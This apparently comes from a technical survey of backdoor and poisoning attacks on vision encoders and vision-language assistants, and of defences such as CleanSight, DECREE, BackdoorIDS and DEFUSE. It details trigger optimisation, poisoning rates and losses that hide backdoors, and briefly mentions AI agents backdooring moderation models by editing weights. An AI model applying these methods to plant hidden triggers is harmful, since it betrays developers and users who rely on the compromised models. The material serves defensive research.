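Triggers combining text and an image were as effective as text triggers, but again mostly because of their text half. The text half alone worked at least 98% of the time for refusals, insertions and jailbreaks, while the image half alone worked at most 3.6% of the time. The image half sometimes helped with substitution, which depends more on the picture. One pair worked 62.5% of the time on LLaVA, while its text half alone worked 47.7% of the time.

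The square, a weak image trigger, worked better with more poisoned examples. With 1,000 of them, or about 5% of the training data, it succeeded 98% to 99.7% of the time on LLaVA for the first three harms, 71.7% for substitution and 65.4% for the hijack. At 1%, training for up to five epochs instead of two also helped, though not reliably for substitution or the hijack. The researchers did not vary the number of clean examples, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

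The hijack's success rate also depends on which parts of the assistant the developer trains. With a 5% poisoning rate and the square trigger, the hijack worked 45.7% of the time when only the language model was trainable, 85.6% when only the encoder was, and 98.4% when everything was. These results suggest that training the encoder along with the language model makes the backdoor more effective.

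A user would have trouble noticing any of this from ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell by about 1.5 points in both models, and by nearly the same amount whatever the trigger or goal, which suggests that the extra training caused the drop rather than the poison. Safety tests could even be misleading. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests. After training with the trigger word, it complied with none of them unless the word was present, because the poisoned set also included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

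### Getting a trigger through a frozen encoder

A frozen image encoder can weaken a plain patch trigger before it reaches the language model, much as the object detector did in the 2021 split-trigger attack. If the noise patch barely changes an image's embeddings, the language model has almost nothing to associate with the attacker's answer.

VL-Trojan, an attack on assistants such as OpenFlamingo, fits its trigger patch to the image encoder in advance. In the benchmark's version, the attacker adjusts a 30-pixel patch on 500 pictures until pictures with the patch form a tight cluster in the encoder's embeddings. A similar search over characters produces a text trigger, "zbw", to accompany the patch.

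In the split-trigger tests on LLaVA, VL-Trojan's optimised trigger pair needed both its image and text halves, while the pair with plain noise worked almost as often without its image half. VL-Trojan's advantage was smaller on Qwen. When the goal was to insert a sentence, VL-Trojan's full pair worked 66.8% of the time and its text half alone worked 22.1% of the time, even after training with examples that contained only one trigger.

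Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *MTAttack* that triggered pictures only need to lie far from clean ones in the embedding space for the attack to work, even if they don't resemble the target. The language model can then learn to associate this new kind of picture with any words the attacker chooses.

This matters most when an attacker wants several triggers with different targets, because each trigger needs a region of its own. For *N* triggers, MTAttack minimises

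$$-\mathrm{mean}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(i,i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}e^{s(i,k)}}$$

Here *s(i, k)* is the similarity between a picture with trigger *i* and the typical embedding of pictures with trigger *k*, and *k* = 0 stands for clean pictures. The formula has the same structure as the InfoNCE loss. It pulls the embeddings of pictures with the same trigger together and pushes them away from those of clean pictures and pictures with other triggers.

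In tests by Wang and colleagues on two assistants and two sets of photographs, VL-Trojan with a single trigger succeeded 94% to 99.9% of the time. With four triggers on MiniGPT-v2 and the Flickr30K photographs, its success rate fell to 75.8%. Nearly all the failures were mix-ups, in which a picture with one trigger produced the target of another (22.5% of triggered pictures). MTAttack succeeded 99.0% of the time, with 0.2% mix-ups.

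The attacker needs a copy of the encoder to design these triggers but no control over the fine-tuning, which is realistic for assistants built on a public encoder. If the developer also trains the encoder during fine-tuning, its embeddings shift, and a trigger fitted to the old embeddings may work less well.

### Keeping the answers fluent

A backdoor that adds a sentence to an answer is easy to spot if the rest of the answer turns into nonsense. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that this can happen when the poisoned answers contain the attacker's text at random positions. The insertions disturb the language patterns the model has learned, and the backdoored model sometimes repeated the inserted text or produced odd phrases such as "eating a spoon".

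Their victim was BLIP-2, an assistant in which a small adaptor connects a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. The attacker trains only the adaptor. The trigger is a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, and the inserted text is the word "banana", a sentence or a web address. TrojVLM adds a second loss to the usual one for predicting the next word:

$$L_{\mathrm{SP}}=-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}(\hat{e}_i,e_i)$$

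where *ê_i* is the embedding that the model predicts for word *i* and *e_i* is the embedding of the correct word. The usual loss rewards only the exact word, while this one also gives partial credit for a word with a similar embedding.

The attack success rate was between 97.5% and 99.7% across three captioning datasets, two question sets and all three inserted texts (a word, a sentence and a web address). The added loss helped only a little, raising the CIDEr caption score on triggered Flickr8k photographs from 108.4 to 114.3 for the sentence and by 2 to 4 points for the other two texts. The clean model scored 113.5.

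Lyu and colleagues deleted the inserted text before computing these scores. The scores therefore show that the rest of the caption still describes the picture, but not whether a web address in the middle of it looks natural to a reader.

### Poisoning without the original data

In TrojVLM, the attacker has all the data used to train the assistant, but someone who downloads a finished assistant, adds a backdoor and republishes it usually lacks that data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces VLOOD, an attack that uses 3,000 picture-text pairs from a different dataset, along with a poisoned copy of each.

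Ordinary training on these 6,000 pairs creates a backdoor easily, but the backdoor spills over. The inserted sentence appeared in 99.9% of the captions for triggered pictures and in 62.7% of those for clean ones. VLOOD uses three measures against this:

1. A distillation loss, *L*<sub>keep</sub>, penalises any difference between the answers of the original and the backdoored model on clean pictures.
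2. A consistency loss, *L*<sub>text</sub>, keeps the predicted words for triggered pictures close to the poisoned caption, in the same spirit as TrojVLM's added loss.
3. A weight λ shifts during training towards whichever kind of picture the model is handling worse.

Together they give

$$L=(1-\lambda)(L_{\mathrm{clean}}+L_{\mathrm{keep}})+\lambda(L_{\mathrm{poison}}+L_{\mathrm{text}})$$

The next table shows the effect of each alone for BLIP-2 on Flickr8k. The first two numeric columns give the share of captions that contain the inserted sentence.

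| Training | Clean pictures | Triggered pictures | CIDEr, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With distillation | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| With consistency loss | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| With shifting weight | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| VLOOD (all three) | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

Distillation alone removes the backdoor along with the spillover. The shifting weight alone confines the backdoor to triggered pictures but makes ordinary captions worse. Using both restores the quality of those captions.

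VLOOD was less well hidden when the assistant answered questions. The score on clean pictures fell from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2 and from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA, enough for a careful user to notice. The datasets were also more alike than the paper's title suggests, since the captioning datasets all show everyday scenes and both question sets use photographs from COCO. An attacker who had only medical scans, for example, might do worse.

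An attacker who controls the finished model may be able to backdoor it without any training. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents did this to image-moderation models by editing the weights directly.

### Poison without a trigger, and triggers in the street

Unlike the other attacks, Shadowcast needs no trigger in the user's picture. The attacker wants the assistant to misdescribe a whole category of ordinary pictures. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that presents junk food as healthy. The lack of a trigger makes Shadowcast closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, although it affects a concept and not just one image.

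To make the assistant mistake cars for bananas, for example, the attacker takes accurately captioned pictures of bananas and changes their pixels slightly until the encoder gives them embeddings like those of cars. A person who checks the data sees a banana with a matching caption, but the assistant receives an embedding close to a car's with that caption, and may learn to call cars bananas.

In *BackdoorVLM*, Shadowcast had a 0% success rate on both assistants, with 200 poisoned pictures and a limit of 8 out of 255 on each colour change. *BackdoorVLM* points out that Shadowcast was designed for pairs of similar concepts, and the pair tested, a car and a banana, have little in common. The result is therefore weak evidence about the junk-food case, where both concepts are food.

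BadVLMDriver (Ni et al., 2024) poisons the training examples of a driving assistant so that a physical object acts as the trigger and changes the driving decision. Most attacks use digital edits as triggers, but here the attacker does not need access to the image file because the car's camera photographs the object in the road. However, an innocent object of the same kind could also set off the backdoor and reveal it.

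### Setting off a text backdoor with a picture

Text triggers are easier to plant, but an attacker often controls the picture and not the question. The attack in *Under the Skin* (October 2026) therefore uses a picture that has the same effect as a trigger word already planted in the language model.

Picture and word embeddings enter the language model as one sequence in a shared space. With the encoder *f* and the projector *P* as before, the attacker therefore looks for a small change δ to a picture *x* such that

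$$\big(P(f(x+\delta))\big)_i\approx e_{\mathrm{trigger}}$$

for some position *i*, where *e*<sub>trigger</sub> is the embedding of the trigger word. The paper proves that such a picture is as effective as the word, but only if the encoder and projector can be inverted and the position of the embedding makes no difference. Neither holds exactly in practice, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

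The researchers planted text backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They made 16 versions of each model, one for every combination of four behaviours and four triggers. For the main test, they used plain black or white images and altered 10% of each image's embeddings, apparently by inserting the trigger's embedding directly without searching for pixels that produce it. The table shows how often some of the models refused to answer when given a black image, for one of the four triggers. The last row is a fourteenth model, included for comparison.

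| Model | No trigger | Trigger word in the text | Trigger in the image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna, 7B | 3.5% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna, 13B | 16.0% | 98.0% | 56.5% |
| InternVL-3, 14B | 16.0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 2.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 2.5% | 99.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemma-3, 4B | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 2.5% | 100% | 61.0% |
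| Llama 3.2, 11B | 10.0% | 98.0% | 9.5% |

The effect varied by trigger and model. Gemma-3 4B refused every time with this trigger, but 55%, 18% and 6.5% of the time with the other three. Llama 3.2 processes images through separate cross-attention instead of placing them in the same sequence as the text, which would explain why the trigger had no effect on that model.

In the paper's headline result, the image raises the attack success rate by up to 330% in relative terms, on Gemma-3 4B. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, a gain that large is possible only where the text trigger itself had added at most about 30 percentage points.

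Finding real pictures that worked was harder. The researchers searched for working changes to 100 COCO photographs on eight of the backdoored models, allowing 500 steps per photograph. They succeeded for all 100 photographs on LLaVA-1.6 13B, for 83 and 48 on two small InternVL models, for 4 each on two others, and for none on the remaining three. A search that ignored the known trigger and optimised the picture against the whole model also succeeded for all 100 on LLaVA-1.6 13B, but needed about 22 times as much computation per step.

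The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, the trigger word and what the trigger does. Someone who planted the text backdoor and released the model would know all this, but an outsider who only suspects a backdoor would not. The planter could use the method against assistants that accept pictures, but not questions, from strangers, like the used-car agents described earlier. Checking the questions for suspicious words would not help, and neither would inspecting the encoder, which is clean.

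### Correcting attention when the assistant is in use

When VLOOD appeared in 2024, Lyu and colleagues knew of no defence designed for assistants that generate text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (CVPR 2026) introduced one of the newer defences, CleanSight, which works on each picture as it arrives and needs no retraining.

Earlier filters of this kind alter the image, for example by blurring it. CleanSight instead examines attention, which controls how much the language model draws on each part of its input. In a backdoored assistant, the image tokens that contain the trigger attract attention that would normally go to the question. In a related result, TrojVLM's backdoor still worked when the researchers set all image tokens to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger.

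CleanSight computes the ratio of attention on image tokens to attention on text tokens for each attention head. In LLaVA-1.5, it does this in layers 10 to 12, where information from the image begins to mix with the question. If the ratios differ too much from those for clean inputs, it removes the image tokens that receive the most attention, and the assistant answers from the remaining tokens.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* poisons half the training data in its main tests, far more than an outside contributor could. Its appendix also covers lower poisoning rates. The table shows the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2 before and after the defence.

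| Poisoning rate | Patch | Overlay | Invisible pattern, different for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| 10% | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
| 1% | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CleanSight wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean pictures in these tests. The patch worked every time at a rate of 1%, whereas the noise square in *BackdoorVLM* almost never did. Both were 30 pixels wide, but the patch was always in the upper left corner while the square's position varied, which may partly explain the difference.

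The defence also worked on Qwen3-VL, a more recent assistant, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. It reduced the success rate of all three attacks from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on clean pictures usually changed by no more than about 1 point, and the largest drop was 2.6 points.

In three further tests, the attacker had full knowledge of CleanSight and trained the backdoor to keep the attention ratios normal, keep CleanSight's anomaly score normal, or spread attention evenly over the picture. With CleanSight in place, the highest attack success rate was 7.4%. Some of these backdoors were weaker even without the defence, which suggests that the trigger has to attract attention to work.

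All the attacks in these tests put the trigger in the image. A trigger word in the question would not change the image tokens, so removing some of those tokens would probably not stop the attack. Text triggers were the most reliable kind in the benchmark, so CleanSight is not a complete defence for an assistant trained on untrusted examples.

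## Finding a backdoor in an encoder without classes

A developer who downloads an encoder rarely has the training data to screen for poison, and fine-tuning on clean captions works only for models like CLIP. Most tools that inspect a finished model look for a class that the model can too easily be made to predict. Neural Cleanse, for example, checks whether the patch needed to produce one class is far smaller than the patches needed for the others. An encoder outputs only embeddings, so there are no classes to check, and the attacker's target could be anywhere in the embedding space.

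The developer could instead train a classifier on top of the encoder and inspect the classifier, but the attacker's target may not be one of the classifier's classes. Even when it is, the usual detectors can fail.

### Supervised detectors on CTRL

The paper that introduced CTRL, an attack that hides a faint colour ripple in unlabelled pictures, tested several of these detectors on it. The tests used CIFAR-10 and gave the detectors labels, which a developer with only an encoder would lack. Neural Cleanse failed in every trial. Its anomaly index averaged 0.72, and only values above 2 signal a backdoor. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate cluster of poisoned pictures within the target class, gave that class a lower score than some clean classes.

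A third detector, SCAn, looks for statistical irregularities in the embeddings. The researchers tested it against CTRL on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean pictures. For comparison, they also tested it on two models trained with labels, one with CTRL's ripple as the trigger and one with a small patch. When set to flag 0.5% of clean pictures, SCAn caught 97% of the triggered pictures for the supervised model with the patch, 63% for the supervised model with the ripple and only 28% for CTRL. When it was allowed to flag 2% of clean pictures, it caught 68% for the supervised model with the ripple but did no better against the patch or CTRL.

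SCAn lost 34 percentage points at the strictest setting when a ripple replaced the patch, and another 35 when contrastive training replaced supervised training. The second drop fits the earlier finding that contrastive training mixes triggered pictures with the target class, which makes them hard for a detector to separate. Neural Cleanse's failure is less informative because the method searches for a small patch, and the ripple covers the whole picture.

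### DECREE: a search for a small universal trigger

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), needs no classes. Huang and colleagues, in *BackdoorIDS*, describe it as the first method to detect whether an encoder contains a backdoor. Where Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that gives every picture the same label, DECREE looks for one that gives every picture the same embedding:

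1. The defender takes a set of pictures, normally a sample of the encoder's training data.
2. The program puts the same trial pattern on all of them and measures how similar their embeddings become.
3. It adjusts the pattern to make the embeddings more alike while covering as little of each picture as possible.
4. If the final pattern is unusually small, the defender suspects the encoder.

In outline, the search minimises

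$$-\mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i'),f(x_j')\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1\quad\text{with}\quad x_i'=(1-m)\,x_i+m\,p$$

Here *p* is the pattern and *m* is a mask, close to 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards similar embeddings and the second penalises a large mask. In a clean encoder, the pattern has to cover much of a picture before a dog and a truck get the same embedding, but in a BadEncoder model a small patch is enough.

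An attacker can avoid both signs DECREE relies on. The trigger can be spread over the whole picture instead of being small, and DRUPE keeps the embeddings of triggered pictures from crowding together. Liu and Zhang built BadVision to leave neither sign, and existing detectors largely missed it in their tests.

In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues later used DECREE to pick out individual triggered pictures. It caught 76.7% of them for Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP, but only 0.1% for BadEncoder and DRUPE. This task is harder than the one DECREE was designed for, since DECREE could find a pattern that marks an encoder as suspect but doesn't match the real trigger closely enough to identify pictures that carry it.

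### BackdoorIDS: covering a picture piece by piece

BackdoorIDS tests a single picture and needs no other data. Huang and colleagues start from the observation that a backdoored encoder responds to a triggered picture almost entirely through the trigger. Covering some of the background therefore hardly changes the embedding. Once the cover hides enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps to a place that fits the rest of the picture. The embedding of an ordinary picture changes more gradually. (CleanSight uses a related shift of attention inside an assistant's language model.)

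The program divides the picture into a grid of 16 × 16 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. It stops after covering three quarters of the squares, because beyond that even ordinary pictures lose so much content that their embeddings jump. It then multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a constant and uses the result as the radius for clustering the whole series. For a triggered picture, the first five embeddings are nearly identical, so the radius is tiny and the later jump splits the series. The program flags the picture if it finds more than one cluster.

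The next table gives the results. The BadCLIP here is the attack by Liang and colleagues.

| Attack | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% | 7.6% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% | 6.9% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 99.99% | 4.1% |
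| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% | 3.0% |

The filter catches most triggered pictures, including BadVision's, but it also rejects about a quarter of clean pictures on the larger encoders. If one picture in a thousand carried BadVision's trigger, there would be about 245 false alarms for every triggered picture caught. The vision transformer's clean accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9% when rejected pictures were counted as errors. A coarser grid of 8 × 8 squares gave a better balance on that model, flagging 6.7% of clean pictures and catching 86.4% of triggered ones.

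The program took about 0.2 seconds per picture for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, which needed 9.9 seconds to respond. Huang and colleagues set the constant to 5 for small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, although they report that a wide range of values works. Heavy JPEG compression stopped the method from recognising BadCLIP's triggers on the vision transformer.

They did not test an attacker who knows about the method. Such an attacker could try to train the encoder so that a triggered picture's embedding moves back gradually as the trigger disappears. This seems feasible because FIDA, the attack on face encoders, already controls how triggered embeddings react to added noise.

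### The Platonic Defense: comparing encoders

The Platonic Defense compares the suspect encoder with encoders the defender trusts. Its name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained separately come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The defence needs only a modest version of this claim, that two encoders can use completely different numbers and still both place a beagle closer to a Labrador than to a truck.

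Chen and colleagues measured how much eight models, including DINOv2, CLIP and the assistant Qwen2-VL, agree on which pictures are nearest neighbours. The models that had learned to recognise what is in a picture agreed substantially. Networks with the same designs but random weights hardly agreed, so the agreement comes from training. A backdoor breaks this agreement for pictures that contain the trigger.

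Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, so the defender trains a network to translate them into a common space. The network scores each picture with an "energy" *E*, which is low when the embeddings fit together:

$$-E=\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

Here *h_s* is the translated embedding from the suspect encoder, *h₁* to *h_K* are those from the trusted encoders, and α and β are learned in training. Training uses embeddings of the same picture, which should get low energy, and of different pictures, which should get high energy. The defender needs a collection of ordinary pictures, but no labels, triggered examples or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

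The paper proves that, for an ideal energy function, the average energy gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least their mutual information, which measures how much one encoder's embedding reveals about the others'. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the encoders' embeddings share more information. But the proof covers random mismatches, in which a picture is given the embedding of another picture chosen at random. An attacker could instead choose an embedding that is only slightly wrong, such as that of a similar breed of dog.

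A second version of the network repairs embeddings. It learns to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embedding, using the trusted embeddings as a guide, and at test time it replaces a false embedding with one that fits the trusted ones. Across the seven attacks on DINO mentioned earlier, this raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5%. For two attacks on CLIP, it reduced the attack success rate to 0%, with 54.8% accuracy on triggered pictures and 64.0% on clean ones.

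Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and can corrupt some of its trusted encoders. This test used four trusted encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP 2, the image encoder AIMv2, and VLM2Vec, which extracts embeddings from an assistant.

| Corrupted encoders | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
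| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.7% | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The defence still works without some of its trusted encoders, but it depends heavily on SigLIP 2. Relying on trusted encoders is a risk even if nobody tampers with the files, because encoders trained on overlapping web data could all have learned the same backdoor. Their outputs for a triggered picture would then agree but be wrong.

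The table also suggests that the repaired embedding depends mostly on the trusted encoders, because accuracy was almost the same whether the suspect encoder's own embedding was clean or triggered. A developer who trusts SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 could often build on them directly. The repair is more useful for a system that already depends on the suspect encoder and would be expensive to rebuild.

### DEFUSE: redrawing the picture from its embedding

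DEFUSE turns an image's embedding back into an image and checks whether the new image shows the same thing as the original. If a photograph of a dog has a trigger that gives it a banana's embedding, the new image should show a banana.

An earlier detector, DeDe, also reconstructs pictures, but its decoder receives some patches of the original along with the embedding. Chen and colleagues found that the decoder relies on these patches and makes little use of the embedding. With a small trigger on traffic signs, DeDe's reconstructions looked like the originals and its AUC fell to 82.4%, although the attack still worked 96% of the time. In the BackdoorIDS tests, DeDe detected only 7% of BadVision's pictures.

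DEFUSE therefore gives the image generator nothing but the embedding. The defender takes Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that draws pictures from text prompts, and trains a small layer to convert the suspect encoder's embedding into four prompt tokens. Training also adjusts the parts of the generator that read the prompt. Chen and colleagues used one pass over clean pictures from 900 ImageNet classes. With *G* for the adapted generator and φ for a trusted encoder, DINOv2 by default, the score is

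$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\Big(\phi(x),\;\phi\big(G(f(x))\big)\Big)$$

A low score means the two pictures show different things. Comparing pixels would not work well, because an embedding keeps little of a picture's layout and even a good reconstruction may show the dog in another pose. On Carlini and Terzis's CLIP attack, the AUC was 0.997 with DINOv2 similarity and 0.735 with pixel distance.

The next table compares DEFUSE with DECREE and with the density score that Hanxun Huang's team developed for screening CLIP's training data. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most triggered pictures with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5 here.

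| Attack | DECREE | Density score | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on unlabelled photographs | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Patch on captioned images | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP (Liang et al.) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

DEFUSE matched or beat the others on every attack, including DRUPE, which hides triggered embeddings among clean ones. Hiding them doesn't prevent detection by DEFUSE, because each triggered embedding still represents the wrong object. DEFUSE also worked on images unlike those in ImageNet, with an AUC of 0.90 on chest X-rays and at least 0.95 on skin lesions and two sets of aerial photographs.

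The results were weaker when only 1% of the pictures carried a trigger and the defender could discard at most 10%. DEFUSE found 92.6% of the poisoned pictures from the patch attack on CLIP, but only 39.4% of those from BadEncoder. Retraining on the remaining pictures left BadEncoder's success rate at 87.9%, no lower than before. Adding a classifier that learns from the most suspicious pictures and 10,000 clean ones raised the share of poisoned pictures found to at least 99.8% for all four attacks tested.

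Chen and colleagues tried two ways of defeating DEFUSE. In the first, the attacker added noise to a triggered picture to make the original and the reconstruction similar as measured by DINOv2. This lowered the AUC to 0.78, and blurring the attacker's noise with random noise raised it to 0.90. In the second, the attacker added up to 30,000 triggered pictures to the generator's training data, about 3% of the total, which had little effect. They did not test an attacker who trains the encoder itself against DEFUSE. DEFUSE might also miss a backdoor that swaps two similar things, such as two speed-limit signs, because both reconstructions would show a road sign.

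### Repairing an encoder by reordering its neurons

A developer can also try to repair an encoder without first confirming that it has a backdoor. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without labels or a reconstructed trigger. The method uses the fact that the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match changes the arrangement of the weights but not the network's outputs.

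Averaging a network with a shuffled copy of itself, however, mixes unrelated neurons and destroys what the network has learned. The method then uses clean pictures to rebuild only the normal behaviour:

1. It makes a copy of the encoder and shuffles its neurons to differ as much as possible from the original.
2. It trains a curve of models between the two and picks one along the curve. Training uses only clean pictures, so nothing restores the response to the trigger.
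3. The chosen model has also lost accuracy. The method reorders its neurons to match the original again, trains a second curve between these two, and picks a model on that curve.
4. It repeats the whole process, usually twice for an encoder.

With θ_A and θ_B for the weights at the two ends, each curve has the form

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_C+t^2\theta_B$$

Training changes only θ_C, bending the curve towards weights that work well on clean pictures. For encoders, Peng and colleagues chose the model at *t* = 0.25. A larger *t*, up to 0.5, removes more of the backdoor but reduces accuracy more.

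They tested the repair on BadEncoder, using 5% of the clean training data for encoders trained with SimCLR and the roughly 120,000 images of COCO for CLIP. The table shows some of the results. In the control, the curve runs between the encoder and a fine-tuned copy, without shuffling.

| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Success, before | Success, control | Success, after |
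|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, traffic signs | 81.1% | 77.6% | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 63.1% | 64.1% | 98.7% | 65.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, house numbers | 72.6% | 66.4% | 99.2% | 34.2% | 3.6% |
| CLIP, linear probe on food | 72.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot on food | 67.7% | 61.7% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 0.3% |

The control didn't work on CLIP, so the shuffling evidently matters. The largest drop in accuracy in any test was about 8 points, on STL-10 with the ImageNet encoder. The paper also proves that shuffling raises an upper limit on the loss for triggered pictures, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so the evidence comes from the experiments.

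Peng and colleagues also tested an attacker who plants the backdoor along an entire curve of models and releases the model at one end. They report that the repair still worked. On encoders, they tested the repair against BadEncoder and CTRL, but not against DRUPE, BadCLIP or BadVision.

### What a developer can check

| Method | What the defender needs | What it judges | Informed attacker tested? |
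|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Weights and a sample of training pictures | The encoder | Yes, BadVision was built to evade detection |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder's embeddings | One picture | No |
| Platonic Defense | Embeddings, ordinary pictures, trusted encoders | One picture, and can repair its embedding | Partly, with corrupted trusted encoders |
| DEFUSE | Embeddings, clean pictures, an image generator, a trusted encoder | One picture | Partly, with added noise and poisoned pictures |
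| Weight symmetry | Weights, clean pictures, the original training method | Nothing, it repairs the encoder | Yes, the repair reportedly held |

The three 2026 methods can detect a backdoor only when a triggered picture arrives. A developer deciding whether to use an encoder doesn't have such a picture, and running ordinary pictures through the filters would reveal only their false alarms. Of the methods in the table, only DECREE tests the encoder itself. If it finds a very small universal trigger, the developer has good reason to reject the download, but an encoder that passes may still contain a backdoor like BadVision.

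None of these methods can certify an encoder as clean, so it makes sense to check its origin and checksum first. If the source is doubtful and a trusted encoder does the job nearly as well, switching is simpler than any of the defences. A developer who has to keep the doubtful encoder could repair it with clean images, measure the loss of accuracy on their own task, and then filter incoming images with DEFUSE or the Platonic Defense. The tests of these methods used older encoders, mainly CLIP, DINO and small ResNets. SigLIP 2 appears in this work only as a trusted encoder.

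## Which downstream uses inherit a backdoor

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor in an encoder can still ask whether it would affect their intended use. Most researchers test an attack only in the one or two uses it was designed for. In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported how each of five published attacks on CLIP affected the backdoored model's behavior in several uses. They call their method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE).

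### How the audit works

The five attacks are BadEncoder, the two BadCLIP attacks, ToxicTextCLIP, and the patch attack by Carlini and Terzis. Every model started from OpenAI's CLIP weights for the ViT-B/32 vision transformer. After planting a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues froze the model and changed only the system around it. Most tests used CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

Some attacks can't work in some downstream uses. For example, a trigger word in a text query can't reach a classifier that receives only image embeddings. Before measuring anything, the researchers therefore checked that the use relies on the relevant part of CLIP, that the trigger can appear in the input, and that the attacker's target is a possible output. If any check failed, they left the entry blank instead of recording a zero, so a low score always means that the attack could have worked in that use but didn't.

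### The swap test

CLIP's two encoders are separate networks, so a clean image encoder can work with a poisoned text encoder, or the other way round. Xiang and colleagues tested all four combinations for each attack except the BadCLIP of Bai and colleagues, which leaves both encoders unchanged. The scaling factor γ in the CLIP score always came from the clean model. The table shows the attack success rate.

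| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 99.98% | 9.9% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP (Liang et al.) | 9.9% | 99.93% | 9.9% | 99.94% |
| Patch on captioned images | 9.9% | 99.99% | 9.9% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |

To put a number on each encoder's contribution, they divide the effect of poisoning that encoder alone by the full effect. For the image encoder this is

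$$\frac{a_{\mathrm{image}}-a_{\mathrm{clean}}}{a_{\mathrm{both}}-a_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where each *a* is a success rate from the table. For the BadCLIP of Liang and colleagues, the result is 0.9999, and the same calculation for the text encoder gives 0.0002. The researchers attribute a backdoor to one encoder only if its share is above 0.7 and leads the next largest by at least 0.2. They also require a full effect of at least 5 percentage points, because dividing by a tiny number would give meaningless shares. ToxicTextCLIP fails this requirement.

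The result for BadEncoder was certain in advance because that attack changes only the image encoder. The other two results are more informative because training on poisoned pairs could have changed the text embeddings instead. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to make that less likely. The swap test shows that the backdoor is in the image encoder, as they intended, but not that the varied captions were the reason.

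He et al. (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, found that the attention heads affected by a backdoor were concentrated in the last layer, while the affected MLPs, the small networks that follow each attention step, were spread over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their normal roles, such as responding to colour or location. A system that reads features from an earlier layer might therefore inherit less of the backdoor than one that reads the final embedding.

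### Classification and retrieval

The next table shows the attack success rate for each complete backdoored model in three uses.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen features | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Liang et al.) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
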